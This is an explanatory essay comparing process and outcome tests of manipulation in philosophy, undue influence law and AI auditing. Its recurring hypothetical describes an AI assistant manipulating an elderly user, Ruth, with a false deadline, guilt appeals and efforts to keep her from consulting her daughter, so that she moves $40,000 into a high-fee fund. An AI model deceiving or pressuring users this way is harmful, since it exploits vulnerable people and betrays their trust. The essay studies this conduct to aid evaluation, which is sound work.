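# Process-based and outcome-based tests of manipulation in law and in AI evaluation

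## What does it mean to test for manipulation by process or by outcome?

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that falls between honest persuasion and force. Familiar examples are guilt trips, false urgency and playing on someone's fears. Judges have long dealt with it in disputes over wills and gifts, and consumer regulators deal with it in advertising. Auditors of AI systems now look for it in chatbot conversations. All of them must decide what counts as proof. A *process test* judges influence by how someone exercised it, meaning the tactics, the relationship and the conditions of the decision. An *outcome test* judges influence by its effects, whether a changed belief, choice or transaction, or a harm.

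In a hypothetical case, Ruth, a 74-year-old retired bookkeeper who lives alone, talks to an AI assistant on her phone most evenings. She has $80,000 in an insured savings account. Over three weeks, the assistant repeatedly brings up an investment fund with high fees. It falsely writes that the offer closes on Friday. It also writes that her daughter would only worry, and that after all their talks it would be sad if Ruth did not trust it on this. Late on Thursday, Ruth moves $40,000 into the fund.

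A reviewer who applies a process test reads the transcript and marks the *tactics*, meaning identifiable moves in a message or conversation. In Ruth's case, these are the false deadline, the appeal to guilt and the attempt to discourage her from asking her daughter. The reviewer also notes that Ruth is lonely, that she has come to rely on the assistant, and that she decided late at night without anyone else's advice. The reviewer could finish all this before anyone learned whether Ruth had moved any money.

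In an outcome test, the reviewer starts from the bank statement and asks what Ruth believed about the fund before and after the conversations, whether she would have moved the money anyway, and whether she is worse off. In principle, the reviewer doesn't need to read the transcript.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

*SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a framework for judging when influence is ethical, defines influence as one agent's action causing a change in another. That definition covers all human communication, so influence in this sense is not a concern in itself. The framework treats rational persuasion as the acceptable kind of influence. Persuading someone rationally means giving them reasons that they can weigh and reject.

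Coercion works by threatened or actual force. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that it usually works in the open, because a robber needs the victim to understand the threat. Sunstein also separates lying from deception. A lie is a statement that the speaker does not believe, made so that someone else will believe it, and it is still a lie if nobody does. Deception, on a standard definition, means intentionally causing a false belief, so it depends on the effect on the listener as well as on what the speaker did.

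Manipulation and deception overlap, but either can occur without the other. In *An Elusive Concept*, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2025) gives an example of manipulation without deception. Someone asks to jump the queue for a photocopier "because I have to make some copies". The statement is true but gives no reason to let them go first, yet people tend to agree because it has the form of a reason. In the reverse case, a man who knows the way to the market tells a stranger "No clue!" to avoid a chat. He deceives the stranger, but it would be odd to say that he manipulates anyone.

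*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups most accounts of manipulation into three families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

The best-known trickery account of manipulation comes from the philosopher Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996). On this account, a manipulator tries to influence another person's beliefs, desires or emotions, each of which has its own ideals. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the matter at hand, desires should follow what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person away from these ideals, as the influencer sees them. The Friday deadline is an attempt to give Ruth a false belief, and the remark about trust is an attempt to make her feel guilty when she has nothing to feel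 guilty about.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) instead defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. This definition covers a system that has learned from Ruth's evening conversations when she is most pliable and tries to influence her then. It fits poorly with nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which most people would call manipulative even though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects, they are hard not to notice. Accounts that treat manipulation as pressure short of coercion handle these cases well but explain little about quiet misdirection.

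Sunstein's own definition, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), is looser. A statement or action is manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, so the test depends heavily on how much engagement counts as sufficient. Sunstein's 2025 book keeps the emphasis on reflective choice, but he doubts that any single definition will cover every case. For the law, *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (Sunstein, 2025) recommends starting with bans on particular practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in schemes that take people's money, because a general legal right risks being both vague and too broad.

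Cohen is more pessimistic about defining manipulation, arguing that neither process nor outcome alone can determine what it is, and that requiring both would exclude too much. For example, someone might present a valid formal proof, expecting that the listener will not follow it and will be too embarrassed to say so. This manipulates the listener even though the process is faultless. Similarly, a neighbour might skilfully rub in a person's wrongdoing until they feel guilty, which is manipulative even if they ought to feel that way. Cohen concludes that people need some prior sense of what manipulation is to know which criterion to apply.

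This argument is persuasive about the concept of manipulation, but it only partly applies to testing. Cohen mostly uses "outcome" to mean the quality of the state of mind that the influence produces, not whether $40,000 changed accounts. A prior feel for manipulation is also a weak standard of proof, since Ruth's daughter and the assistant's developer will each have their own. Courts and auditors need criteria that two reviewers could apply to the same evidence with some hope of agreeing, even if the criteria miss a few of the philosophers' cases.

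### Does a failed attempt count?

Some verbs imply success. If a friend stays home, nobody has persuaded them to come to dinner, though someone may have urged them to. Philosophers disagree about whether "manipulate" implies success.

Martin Wilkinson, whom Cohen quotes, defines manipulation as "intentionally and successfully influencing someone" by methods that pervert the person's decision-making. On this definition, a failed attempt to manipulate someone is not manipulation. Noggle (1996) took the opposite view by modelling manipulation on lying. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, and trying to lead someone astray is still manipulative if the person doesn't follow. Yet Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, introduces manipulation as "a means by which a person is gotten to do something", which seems to require success. Ordinary usage seems to support both readings, and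 even a careful writer can switch between them without noticing.

While Sunstein was writing the 2025 book, someone signing as an awards committee sent an email saying that one of Sunstein's recent publications, which was about manipulation, was in line for a prize. The email asked Sunstein to click a link, and Sunstein did not. The email seems clearly manipulative, even though it would be strange to say that the sender manipulated Sunstein.

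Distinguishing the adjective "manipulative" from the verb "manipulate" may settle most of the dispute. The adjective describes conduct, while the verb, with a person as its object, describes what happened to that person. Noggle draws a similar line between acting manipulatively and being manipulated, and treats the first as basic. Whether the conduct or its effect matters more depends on who is asking. If Ruth wants her money back, there must be a transfer to undo. A regulator deciding whether the assistant should keep talking to a million other people has reason to care about attempts that failed on Ruth.

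### Tactic and effect can come apart

In an outcome test, an *effect* is the difference an influence makes to belief or behaviour compared with what would have happened without it. Tactics and effects can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations.

| | Effect present | Effect absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Tactic present** | The assistant invents the Friday deadline. Ruth moves $40,000 that she would otherwise have left alone. | The assistant invents the same deadline. Ruth phones her daughter and leaves the money where it is. |
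| **Tactic absent** | The assistant describes the fund's fees, risks and likely returns accurately and suggests taking a week. Ruth finds the case convincing and moves the money. | The assistant gives the same accurate description. Ruth thinks it over and stays with her savings account. |

A reviewer with only an outcome test has nothing to report if Ruth phones her daughter and keeps her money. Less obviously, the same is true if Ruth had decided to buy the fund before the assistant mentioned it. She still moves the $40,000, but the false deadline made no difference to her decision, so its measured effect is zero.

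Honest persuasion creates the opposite problem. Good arguments are meant to change minds, so an outcome test that counts every changed belief or purchase will classify good advice as manipulation along with bad, and the most convincing advisers will score as the most manipulative.

Limiting an outcome test to harmful effects only partly fixes it. Ruth could lose $8,000 on faultless advice if the fund drops by a fifth, or gain $8,000 after being lied to about a deadline if it rises by a fifth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, few philosophers, if any, hold that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target. If they did, the long argument over well-meant manipulation by doctors and governments would make little sense. A harm requirement may still be sensible policy, since regulators cannot pursue every case, but it changes the question from whether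 someone manipulated Ruth to whether she was harmed by it.

When a reviewer finds an effect but records no tactic, the reviewer's list of tactics may also be too short. Cohen describes a schemer who wants a colleague to be furious with an innocent third person. The schemer reports a blunder truthfully, but names the culprit late enough that the colleague spends a few sentences blaming the innocent person. Some of that anger remains even after the colleague learns who was responsible. An assistant could do something similar to Ruth by describing the fund's past returns on Monday and its fees on Thursday, once she had grown attached to the idea. A reviewer looking only for false statements would find none in the transcript and pass it.

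### Compared with what, and who has to prove it?

Measuring an effect requires a *counterfactual*, an account of what would have happened otherwise. Comparing Ruth in March with Ruth in February doesn't provide one, because her bank might have cut its interest rate that month. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains that a person's initial state is a problematic baseline because people change without anyone manipulating them, and many of those changes are good.

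The effect of the conversations on Ruth is the difference between what she does after them and what she would have done without them. Nobody can observe both, so researchers compare groups. Suppose they randomly assign 200 people like Ruth, half to talk with the assistant and half to have no conversation, and 30 of the first hundred buy the fund compared with 22 of the second. The estimated average effect of the conversations is then 8 percentage points, subject to random error.

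Even this figure depends on the choice of comparison. If a third group of 100 people talked to an assistant that described the same fund honestly, and 29 of them bought it, the manipulative tactics would account for only one percentage point of the difference. Most of the 8-point effect on purchases would come from talking to an assistant at all, so the 1-point difference is the relevant measure of the effect of manipulativeness.

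The invented figures also show why it matters who bears the *burden of proof*, the duty to produce enough evidence or lose. In most civil cases a claimant must show that a fact is more likely than not, while criminal courts require much stronger proof. Suppose Ruth is one of the 30 buyers and her only evidence is the group figures. If the conversations put nobody off buying, they caused 8 of the 30 purchases, or about 27 percent. That is well below the civil standard, so Ruth would lose. So would each of the other 29 buyers, although the assistant had clearly changed what some of them did.

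Ruth could meet a process test more easily if she can get the transcript, because it contains the false deadline. When even the process is hidden, courts can sometimes shift the burden of proof with a *presumption*, a conclusion they draw from certain proven facts unless the other side disproves it.

### Intent is a further question

Neither test, as described so far, depends on anyone's intent. The assistant may send the false deadline because a developer instructed it to, or because training rewarded sales and false deadlines increase them. In both cases, Ruth reads the same message and pays the same amount.

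Noggle would object to leaving out intent. On the 1996 account, only intent distinguishes manipulating from counselling, so Noggle thinks it is a mistake to define manipulation by a list of inherently manipulative tactics. Describing starving children in vivid detail can be an attempt to play on someone's emotions, or a sincere attempt to make that person feel what the facts warrant. If the assistant warns Ruth that inflation is reducing the value of her savings, it appeals to her fear, but it may also be telling her something she needs to know. A reviewer who flags every appeal to fear will flag sincere warnings as well as manipulative ones.

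But intent is very hard to establish, as Noggle concedes. To decide whether Smith manipulates Jones with a remark that makes Jones angry, one must know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what Smith expects the remark to do. Noggle concludes that manipulation is a poor candidate for blame and punishment, and that people should examine their own consciences. That advice doesn't help someone auditing a chatbot. Carroll and colleagues propose that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, but they note that there is no consensus on how to establish this, partly because a language model's representation of the world is hard to access.

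Philosophers also disagree about whether intent should decide the matter at all. Noggle accepts that an advertiser who sincerely believes an absurd sales pitch does not manipulate anyone, but notes that the philosopher Gillian Brock finds this counterintuitive. Protecting Ruth seems to require siding with Brock. Other trickery theorists use an objective standard, which depends on whether the belief *is* false or the fear *is* out of proportion, whatever the influencer thinks. Noggle objects that nobody has a procedure for deciding which facts are relevant or how much fear is fitting. That is true for many emotions, but a reviewer can check whether a deadline exists.

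## How do courts infer undue influence when nobody saw the pressure?

Ruth's conversations left a transcript, but most disputed gifts leave no such record. The conversations behind them took place in a kitchen or at a bedside, the donor (the person who made the gift) has often died, and the only surviving witness may be the person who has the money. English judges have handled such cases for more than two hundred years through the law of *undue influence*, which lets a court undo a gift or contract that someone obtained by abusing their influence over another person.

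Lawyers usually start from *Huguenin v Baseley* (1807), in which a widow had transferred property to a clergyman who managed her affairs. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, was willing to assume that she intended and understood the gift. He focused on "how the intention was produced" and whether her advisers had taken the care they owed her. The Court of Appeal still relied on that passage in *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002). This is a strict process test, because even a gift made deliberately and with full understanding can fail it.

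### A gift that nobody had asked for

In Allcard v Skinner (1887), the Court of Appeal heard the case of a donor who could point to no particular act of pressure. Miss Allcard had joined an Anglican sisterhood, taken vows of poverty, chastity and obedience, and given a substantial inheritance to its Mother Superior. After leaving, she sued to get it back. Lord Justice Lindley found that nobody had exerted unfair influence on her beyond what came with the training, the vows and the rules, but he held that she had still given under a pressure she could not resist while it lasted. No independent person had told her that she could not recover the property if she left. All three judges agreed that she had once had the right to undo the gifts, but she lost because the majority thought she had waited too long to sue.

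The judges gave two reasons for interfering without proof of misconduct. Lord Justice Cotton relied on public policy, under which the court steps in to prevent people from abusing such relationships, without having to find that the recipient did anything wrong. Lindley's reason had more to do with evidence. Influence of this kind works in circumstances "which render proof of it impossible", so courts had required recipients to prove that they had not used it.

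These reasons usually lead to the same result, but they can lead to different results when a judge believes the recipient. If the rule only makes up for missing evidence, an honest recipient with a good account of events should be able to keep the gift. If it exists to protect relationships of trust in general, even an honest recipient may have to return the gift.

### The two facts a claimant must prove

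In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), the House of Lords restated the law of undue influence while deciding eight appeals about wives who had mortgaged their share of the family home to secure their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion the other four judges supported, described two forms of misconduct. The first is overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The second is taking unfair advantage of the influence that a relationship gives, perhaps without any persuasion, because the person being influenced is already disposed to agree.

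In *Nolan v Jude* (2024), the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries, explained that undue influence is one wrong that a claimant can prove in two ways. Lawyers often call these actual and presumed undue influence, which makes them sound like separate wrongs. To prove actual undue influence, the claimant proves directly what the recipient did. For presumed undue influence, the claimant proves two background facts, from which the court will infer undue influence unless the recipient rebuts the inference.

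The first fact is a *relationship of trust and confidence*, in which one person relies on another or is under the other's influence. Judges take this influence for granted, and will not hear evidence against it, in a few relationships, such as parent and young child, guardian and ward, trustee and beneficiary, solicitor and client, doctor and patient, and religious adviser and follower. They do not assume that the trusted person abused the influence.

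Everyone else must prove the relationship of influence. Lord Nicholls left husbands and wives off the list because it is not strange for a wife to give her husband large financial benefits out of affection. Elderly parents who give to their adult children are not on it either. Yet *Undue Influence Inter Vivos and the Elderly* (Burns, 2002), a study of Australian cases, lists recurring disputes that include gifts from old people to a child or carer they depend on.

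In *Enal v Singh* (2022), a Privy Council case from Trinidad and Tobago, a document helped to prove the relationship. Mr Maharaj, a successful property owner aged over 90, sold land belonging to his son Ravi to his daughter, his grandson Kiran and two other relatives for $500,000. The only expert valuer put the land's value at about $5.5 million. Ravi was not told of the sale, never received the money and died a week later.

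The case involved two powers of attorney, documents that authorise one person to act for another. Ravi signed the first in 1964, as a student in Canada, and Mr Maharaj used it to make the sale. Mr Maharaj signed the second in 2004, giving Kiran wide control over his own property and investments. The trial judge found that Mr Maharaj was not confused or weak-minded, and that nobody had proved a relationship of trust. The Privy Council held that the judge had overlooked the 2004 power. It could not raise the presumption of undue influence by itself, but it was evidence that Mr Maharaj trusted Kiran with his affairs. Together with such an odd sale, that was enough for the court to infer undue influence, even though, on the family's account, Kiran had never used the power.

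The second fact is a transaction that calls for an explanation. Lord Nicholls took this test from Lindley's judgment in Allcard, where the gift had to be too large to explain by friendship, family ties, charity or other ordinary motives. Without that limit, judges would have to suspect every birthday present from a child to a parent and every reasonable solicitor's bill. Judges compare the transaction with what people in that relationship normally do. A wife's guarantee of her husband's business overdraft does not usually call for an explanation, because the business often supports them both. An unfair result counts as evidence of undue influence, and the claimant does not have to prove a loss.

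Once the claimant has proved both facts, the recipient must produce evidence that the giver decided freely. The worse the transaction was for the giver, the stronger that evidence must be. Lord Nicholls compared this shift in the burden with the way courts treat certain accidents. When a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, for example, a judge can infer that someone was careless without knowing what happened inside. On this view the presumption is an inference from circumstances, which is close to Lindley's reason for the rule.

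The presumption does not apply to wills, where a challenger must prove the pressure itself. *Led but not driven*, a case note in Trusts and Estates, reports that the High Court kept the two sets of rules separate in MacDougall v Thomas (2026), a dispute over nine transactions or groups of transactions across some 15 years.

### One gift through every step

Hammond v Osborn shows how hard it can be to rebut the presumption. Dennis Pritler was a 72-year-old retired teacher who lived alone. Around Easter 1998 a neighbour, Susan Osborn, found him in distress outside a supermarket and helped him home. She began doing his shopping and having tea with him. That July she found him collapsed in his kitchen, two days after an accident. After he came home from hospital in October, she gave him two meals a day and paid his bills from his account. She came to think of herself as a daughter to him.

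Pritler offered her his savings three times, and each time she said nothing. On the evening he was admitted to hospital again in September 1999, he told her to cash in all his investments and keep the money. Her son, a former bank branch manager, added them up with her at her house. She wrote four cheques to herself for a total of £297,005, nearly 92 percent of Pritler's liquid assets, and he signed three of them. That left him with about £27,000 in cash, a house worth about £130,000 and an income of about £14,000 a year. Cashing in the investments also created a tax bill of nearly £50,000. He died that November without a will, and a cousin, Margaret Hammond, sued on behalf of the estate.

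The trial judge believed Mrs Osborn. He found that the gift was Pritler's own idea, that she had done nothing to encourage it, and that Pritler had been thinking about it for nearly a year. He therefore let the gift stand, but the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed his decision.

Mrs Osborn's side had conceded that there was a relationship of trust and a gift large enough to call for an explanation, so she had to prove that Pritler made the gift "only after full, free and informed thought about it". She had never told him the total, how much of his savings it was, how little it left him or what tax he might owe. Nobody else had advised him either, and her son testified that he was acting for his mother. The year of reflection did not help her, because the relationship had continued throughout. She still thought of the money as Pritler's and would have looked after him, but this did not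 help her either, because there was no evidence that she had promised him she would pay the tax.

Her counsel's main argument was that blameless conduct rebuts the presumption. Sir Martin Nourse replied, using Cotton's words from Allcard, that the court acts on public policy, so even unimpeachable conduct does not rebut it. Nourse did not think her conduct was unimpeachable, because after Pritler's death she had twice falsely told a solicitor that she had no papers relating to his estate. But Lord Justice Ward was prepared to accept that she had done nothing reprehensible, and still set the gift aside.

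On the trial judge's findings, Pritler wanted Mrs Osborn to have the money, but the decision to protect him returned it to his estate, for the benefit of relatives with whom he had very weak ties.

### Similar cases in Australia and Canada

In *Johnson v. Buttress* (1936), the High Court of Australia set aside a gift without proof of actual pressure. John Buttress, a labourer who could not read or write, lost his wife in December 1930. Over the next few months he made wills in favour of his stepson's child, then his sister and niece, then Mary Johnson, a relative of his late wife who had been kind to her. In April 1931, aged about 67, he transferred his cottage to Mrs Johnson at her solicitor's office, without independent advice. The cottage was nearly all he owned, and its rent was his only income.

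Justice Dixon thought the evidence too thin to prove that Mrs Johnson had used her influence improperly, and decided the case on the presumption. He thought it fair to put the burden on someone in her position because they know how the gift came about and have chosen to accept a benefit that may well come from an abuse of trust. He also reasoned that the two people are so close that an outsider cannot easily tell why the gift was made. Justice Starke doubted that there was a special relationship, but held that the trial judge could infer actual pressure from Buttress's limited abilities, the improvident gift and the lack of proper advice. The two ways of proving undue influence evidently overlap. Dixon noted that when a relationship is not on the list, the facts that prove it will almost always make the transaction look suspicious too.

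In Geffen v Goodman Estate (1991), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the trust in dispute. Justice Wilson first asked whether the relationship had an inherent potential for domination, whatever its label. She would have required the claimant to prove an unfair result as well for a commercial contract, but not for a gift.

### What independent advice has to do

Recipients often try to rebut the presumption by proving that the giver took independent advice. In Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar (1929), the Privy Council said this would most obviously work if an independent and qualified person had explained the nature and effect of the gift so fully that the court could be satisfied the giver acted freely. A lawyer had advised the elderly giver in that case, but the lawyer did not know that she was giving away practically everything she owned, and the gift failed.

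In Etridge, Lord Nicholls set out the minimum a solicitor must do when advising a wife who is about to guarantee her husband's debts. The solicitor must explain what the documents mean in practice, including that she could lose her home or become bankrupt, and discuss with her the size of the debt and whether the couple have other means of paying it. The solicitor must also tell her clearly that the choice is hers and check that she wants to go ahead. All this should happen face to face, in plain language and without the husband in the room. The solicitor does not have to approve of her decision, since adults may make unwise ones, but should refuse to act if it is glaringly obvious that she is being grievously wronged.

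A gift may fail even if the giver received good advice. Lord Nicholls accepted that someone can fully understand a gift and still make it under another person's influence, so judges must decide on the facts whether the advice freed the giver from that influence. The case index entry for *Hammond v Osborn and Another* lists a later example, *Niersmans v Pesticcio* (2004), in which a man with learning difficulties had given a house to his sister. The gift failed despite an attempt at independent legal advice.

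Independent advice is not essential either. In Nolan v Jude, Austin Jude, an ailing businessman in St Lucia, transferred land to his son Vandyke, who was also his lawyer. Two of Austin's daughters sued, and the Eastern Caribbean Court of Appeal set the transfers aside because Vandyke had not proved that his father took independent advice. The Privy Council restored them. It held that ordinary motives could explain the gifts, partly because Vandyke had worked hard to sort out his father's land holdings. It added that Vandyke would have rebutted any presumption anyway, because Austin still wanted to "call the shots". Austin had made even his favourite daughter sign an agreement to consult him on everything when she held his power of attorney.

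In both Hammond and Nolan, the trial judge had believed the recipient and found no pressure. But Vandyke had evidence of his father's independence, while Mrs Osborn mostly had evidence of her own good behaviour. That distinction seems sensible, but the Privy Council blurred it by also accepting that the trial judge's general finding of no actual undue influence rebutted the presumption. A very similar finding had not been enough in Hammond.

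Legal advice can also protect a lender, which cannot see what happens in a couple's home. Under Lord Nicholls's approach, when a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, the bank must take reasonable steps to see that she understands the risk, but it need not investigate the marriage. It usually obtains written confirmation from her solicitor that he or she has advised her. If the bank does not take these steps, it may lose its security if the wife later proves undue influence.

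In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank* (2025), the UK Supreme Court applied this rule to a loan that was only partly for one partner's debts. Catherine Waller-Edwards and her partner had remortgaged their home for £384,000, and the bank required £39,500 of that to go towards his car loan and credit card. The lower courts had treated this as joint borrowing, which does not normally require the bank to take special steps. The Supreme Court held that the bank must take those steps whenever more than a trivial part of a non-commercial joint loan pays off one borrower's debts. A bank can apply that test by looking at the transaction itself, without judging how likely it is that one partner is pressuring the other.

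### What exactly is the wrong?

Scholars disagree about why courts should undo these transactions, and the reason chosen affects which evidence matters. Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin, in a 1995 essay that Burns discusses, argue that the problem is the giver's impaired consent. In their view, the giver depends so heavily on the recipient that they cannot properly manage their own affairs within the relationship, even though the recipient may be entirely innocent. The High Court of Australia similarly distinguishes undue influence from other doctrines by its concern with the "quality of the consent". This view implies a process test that examines the conditions of the decision, such as how dependent the giver was and whether anyone else could advise them. The recipient's tactics would matter mainly as evidence of impaired consent.

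Rick Bigwood replied in 1996 that the wrong is exploitation, which can be passive. A recipient exploits a dependent giver by accepting a large benefit without making sure the giver has decided independently. This implies a process test of the recipient's conduct, including what they failed to do. A reviewer with a checklist of tactics would find little to mark against Mrs Osborn before the gift, because her failure was not mentioning the figures.

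The choice between excessive dependence and exploitation could decide cases, since Burns considers excessive dependence generally harder to prove. Burns also thinks the House of Lords avoided choosing in Etridge. Lord Nicholls wrote there that undue influence means the misuse of influence, which sounds like Bigwood's view, but he also tied it to whether consent expressed free will.

Mindy Chen-Wishart argues that Allcard contradicts both theories, because the judges cleared the Mother Superior of selfish motives and described the gift as willing. *Identifying Norms in the Parent-Child Relationship* adopts Chen-Wishart's alternative, a relational account in which courts protect valuable relationships of trust by upholding the norms that govern them, especially the norm that the trusted person must not put their own interests ahead of the other's welfare. A judge applying this account would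 have to combine process and outcome tests, considering both how the trusted person behaved and what the transaction did to the giver. The essay infers from English cases that a parent should not ordinarily make a gift to an adult child that leaves the parent without the means to live in old age. But it also cites De Wind v Wedge (2008), in which the court upheld a mother's gift to her son of the entire proceeds of her only house. The essay concedes that such norms are less clear than a statutory rule.

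Allcard is weaker evidence against the older theories than Chen-Wishart suggests. Lindley called the gifts willing, but he also held that Miss Allcard could not resist the pressure behind them, which is hard to reconcile with unimpaired consent. Bigwood's version of exploitation does not require a selfish motive. Cotton's public policy reason is harder to explain under either theory, because a rule meant to prevent abuse will sometimes undo a gift that was freely made and accepted in good faith, as Pritler's may have been.

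## How much does the result count in an undue influence case?

English judges describe undue influence in terms of how someone came to agree, but in practice they often start from what the person gave away, as in Dennis Pritler's case. Beyond that, how much the result counts depends on what else the claimant can prove and where they sue.

### When the claimant can prove the pressure

A claimant who can prove pressure directly does not need the presumption, and she does not have to show that the transaction was bad for her. The English Court of Appeal had required her to show "manifest disadvantage" in BCCI v Aboody, but the House of Lords overruled that requirement in CIBC Mortgages v Pitt (1993). Lord Browne-Wilkinson called actual undue influence "a species of fraud", whose victim can have the transaction set aside "as of right". Lord Nicholls repeated in Etridge that disadvantage is not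 a necessary ingredient, though he added that disputes seldom arise over harmless transactions. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025), a barrister's survey updated that June, still takes Lord Nicholls's judgment as the most authoritative statement of the law.

The remaining question is whether the pressure must have changed what the person did. In UCB v Williams (2002), Mrs Williams had mortgaged the family home to secure a £640,000 loan to her husband's business partnership. The trial judge found that her husband had used undue influence and lied to her about the transaction, but also that she would have signed anyway. According to the judgment on BAILII, a free case law database, the lender argued that the husband's conduct could not have "brought about" a signature she would have given regardless. Her barrister relied on an earlier case in which the seller of a bookshop had lied about its profits.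 The Court of Appeal had held in that case that once the lies had induced the buyers to sign, it was wrong to ask what they would have done if they had known the truth.

Mrs Williams won her appeal. Litigation Letter's *Undue influence* reported that the court saw no reason why a husband who had obtained his wife's consent by fraud should escape by proving that she would have made the same choice freely. So a claimant must prove that the pressure led her to agree, but not that she would otherwise have refused. If the trial judge was right that Mrs Williams would have agreed anyway, an outcome test would have shown no effect.

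### California's four factors

California's legislators gave the result a larger role. Their definition grew out of a study that the San Francisco Superior Court began in 2009, when the state's Probate Code did not define undue influence. In *Undue Influence*, Quinn, Goldman and colleagues (2010) reviewed what lawyers and social workers had written on the subject and kept finding the same four elements. Quinn and Heisler (2019), in slides also titled *Undue Influence*, list these as the victim's characteristics, the influencer's power, the tactics and an unfair outcome.

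Since January 2014, California law has defined undue influence in disputes over wills, trusts and the financial abuse of elders as "excessive persuasion" that makes someone act, or refrain from acting, by overcoming their free will, and that "results in inequity" (FindLaw, *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, 2025). This definition combines a process, a causal link and an outcome. Courts must consider four factors when they decide whether undue influence produced a result.

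Suppose Frank, an 81-year-old widower in Oakland, breaks his hip and hires a home aide named Dale. Four months later, Frank signs over his $600,000 house to Dale for nothing. Frank dies the following spring, and his sister Joan, who was to inherit the house under his will, sues.

The court would look at Frank's vulnerability. Evidence of vulnerability includes illness, injury, age, impaired thinking, distress, isolation and dependency, as well as whether the influencer knew or should have known about them. Frank could not wash or drive without help and was taking strong painkillers. Dale knew this because he handed Frank the pills.

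Dale's apparent authority matters too. He had no legal power over Frank, but the statute lists care providers alongside relatives, lawyers, doctors and spiritual advisers. Plotkin, Spar and Horwitz (2016), in *Assessing Undue Influence*, point out that a carer can gain power out of proportion to their actual status if the person they look after believes the carer is irreplaceable.

The part of the statute most like a reviewer's checklist is its list of actions and tactics. The list includes controlling someone's medication, sleep, information or contact with other people, as well as starting changes to their property and making those changes hastily, secretly or at an inappropriate time or place. Dale did several of these things. He answered the phone and told Joan that Frank was asleep, and he told Frank that Joan wanted to put him in a nursing home. He then downloaded a deed, said that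 he knew about property law, and brought a notary to the house at nine in the evening. The list also includes "use of affection", in the same line as intimidation and coercion. Most carers and relatives ought to be affectionate, so affection can be suspicious only in combination with something else.

To judge the equity of the result, the court would consider what the deal cost Frank, whether it departed from his earlier plans, how the house compared in value with anything he received, and whether such a gift suited the relationship. Frank had known Dale for four months and had already paid him for his work. Joan has a strong case on all four factors.

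Now suppose Dale had been Frank's friend for twenty years, and Frank proposed the gift himself, told Joan about it and saw his own lawyer. Joan would probably lose, even though Frank still gave away a $600,000 house for nothing, because under the statute an inequitable result, "without more", is not sufficient proof of undue influence.

The case would be harder if Dale had used the same tactics but paid $600,000 for the house. Frank's estate would be no poorer, and Joan could point only to his earlier wish that she should have the house. Under the wording of the definition, Dale might keep it, whereas an English court could undo the sale under Pitt. A Californian judge might still undo the sale too, because the legislature declared that the definition supplements the common law without superseding it (FindLaw, *California Code, Probate Code*, 2026).

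The statute assigns no weights to the factors. Plotkin and colleagues note that a court may find undue influence without finding any particular factor, and that the factors mainly affect which evidence a court will admit. The term "excessive persuasion" is almost as imprecise. In Lintz v Lintz (2014), a California appeals court remarked that the phrase might call to mind *Lysistrata*, the Greek comedy in which women refuse to sleep with their husbands until the men negotiate peace.

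### When a will looks unnatural

American courts also use results to decide who bears the burden of proof in disputes over wills. English claimants get no presumption of undue influence in these cases, but in most American states a challenger can shift the burden by proving a confidential relationship and *suspicious circumstances*. The Restatement (Third) of Property, an influential summary of American law, lists eight such circumstances. *Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished* (Spivack, 2010) quotes the full list.

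Six of the eight circumstances concern how the will came about. A court considers whether the person was weak in body or mind, whether the beneficiary helped to prepare the will, whether anyone disinterested gave advice, and whether there was secrecy or haste. It also considers whether the relationship had changed the person's attitude to others, and whether the will followed a settled plan. The other two circumstances concern what the will contains: whether it breaks sharply with earlier wills, and whether a reasonable person would regard its terms as "unnatural, unjust, or unfair", for example because it suddenly disinherits a deserving relative for no apparent reason.

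The contents of a will can be evidence of undue influence. Most people leave their property to their families, so a will that leaves everything to a recent acquaintance needs more explaining than one that divides it among the children. But an unusual will is evidence only if it is unusual for that person. It isn't odd for a woman to leave out a brother she has not spoken to for thirty years. Plotkin and colleagues therefore treat a will as equitable if it matches what the person wanted, however it treats the family. That is fair to unconventional people, but it makes the result much less useful as evidence, because what the person wanted is usually what is in dispute.

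Leslie (1996), in *The Myth of Testamentary Freedom*, argues that many judges in undue influence cases ask whether they themselves approve of the will. One of her examples is Rechtzigel, a Minnesota case from 1986, in which a father left most of his estate to his daughter and excluded his son. The daughter had pressed him repeatedly to change his will. She hired her own lawyer, more or less dictated the main clause, and drove her father to sign it. His nurse described him as confused, and his two previous wills had treated the children equally. The court upheld the will, partly because the father had once sold his son a farm cheaply, so the children ended up roughly equal.

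In Gaines, a 1987 Texas case, a woman left everything to the man she had lived with for five years, and her sons challenged the will. The court cited no evidence that he had chosen the lawyer, tried to influence the terms or kept her from her family, but it dwelt on their heavy drinking, his temper and his seven marriages. It upheld the jury's finding of undue influence, reasoning that the will was so "unnatural" that she would not have made it without his influence. The court thus used an unconventional result to fill a gap in the evidence about process and causation, whereas the Rechtzigel court excused a very suspicious process because the result looked fair.

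Leslie also examined 160 reported decisions from 1985 to 1989. In at least 70 of them, the challenger and the beneficiary were equally close relatives of the deceased, and the will failed in 18, or about a quarter. In another 36, relatives challenged a will that favoured people outside the family, and half of those wills failed. Judges were also more willing to call a relationship "confidential" when the beneficiary was not a relative, so their view of the result may have affected a finding that is supposed to be about process.

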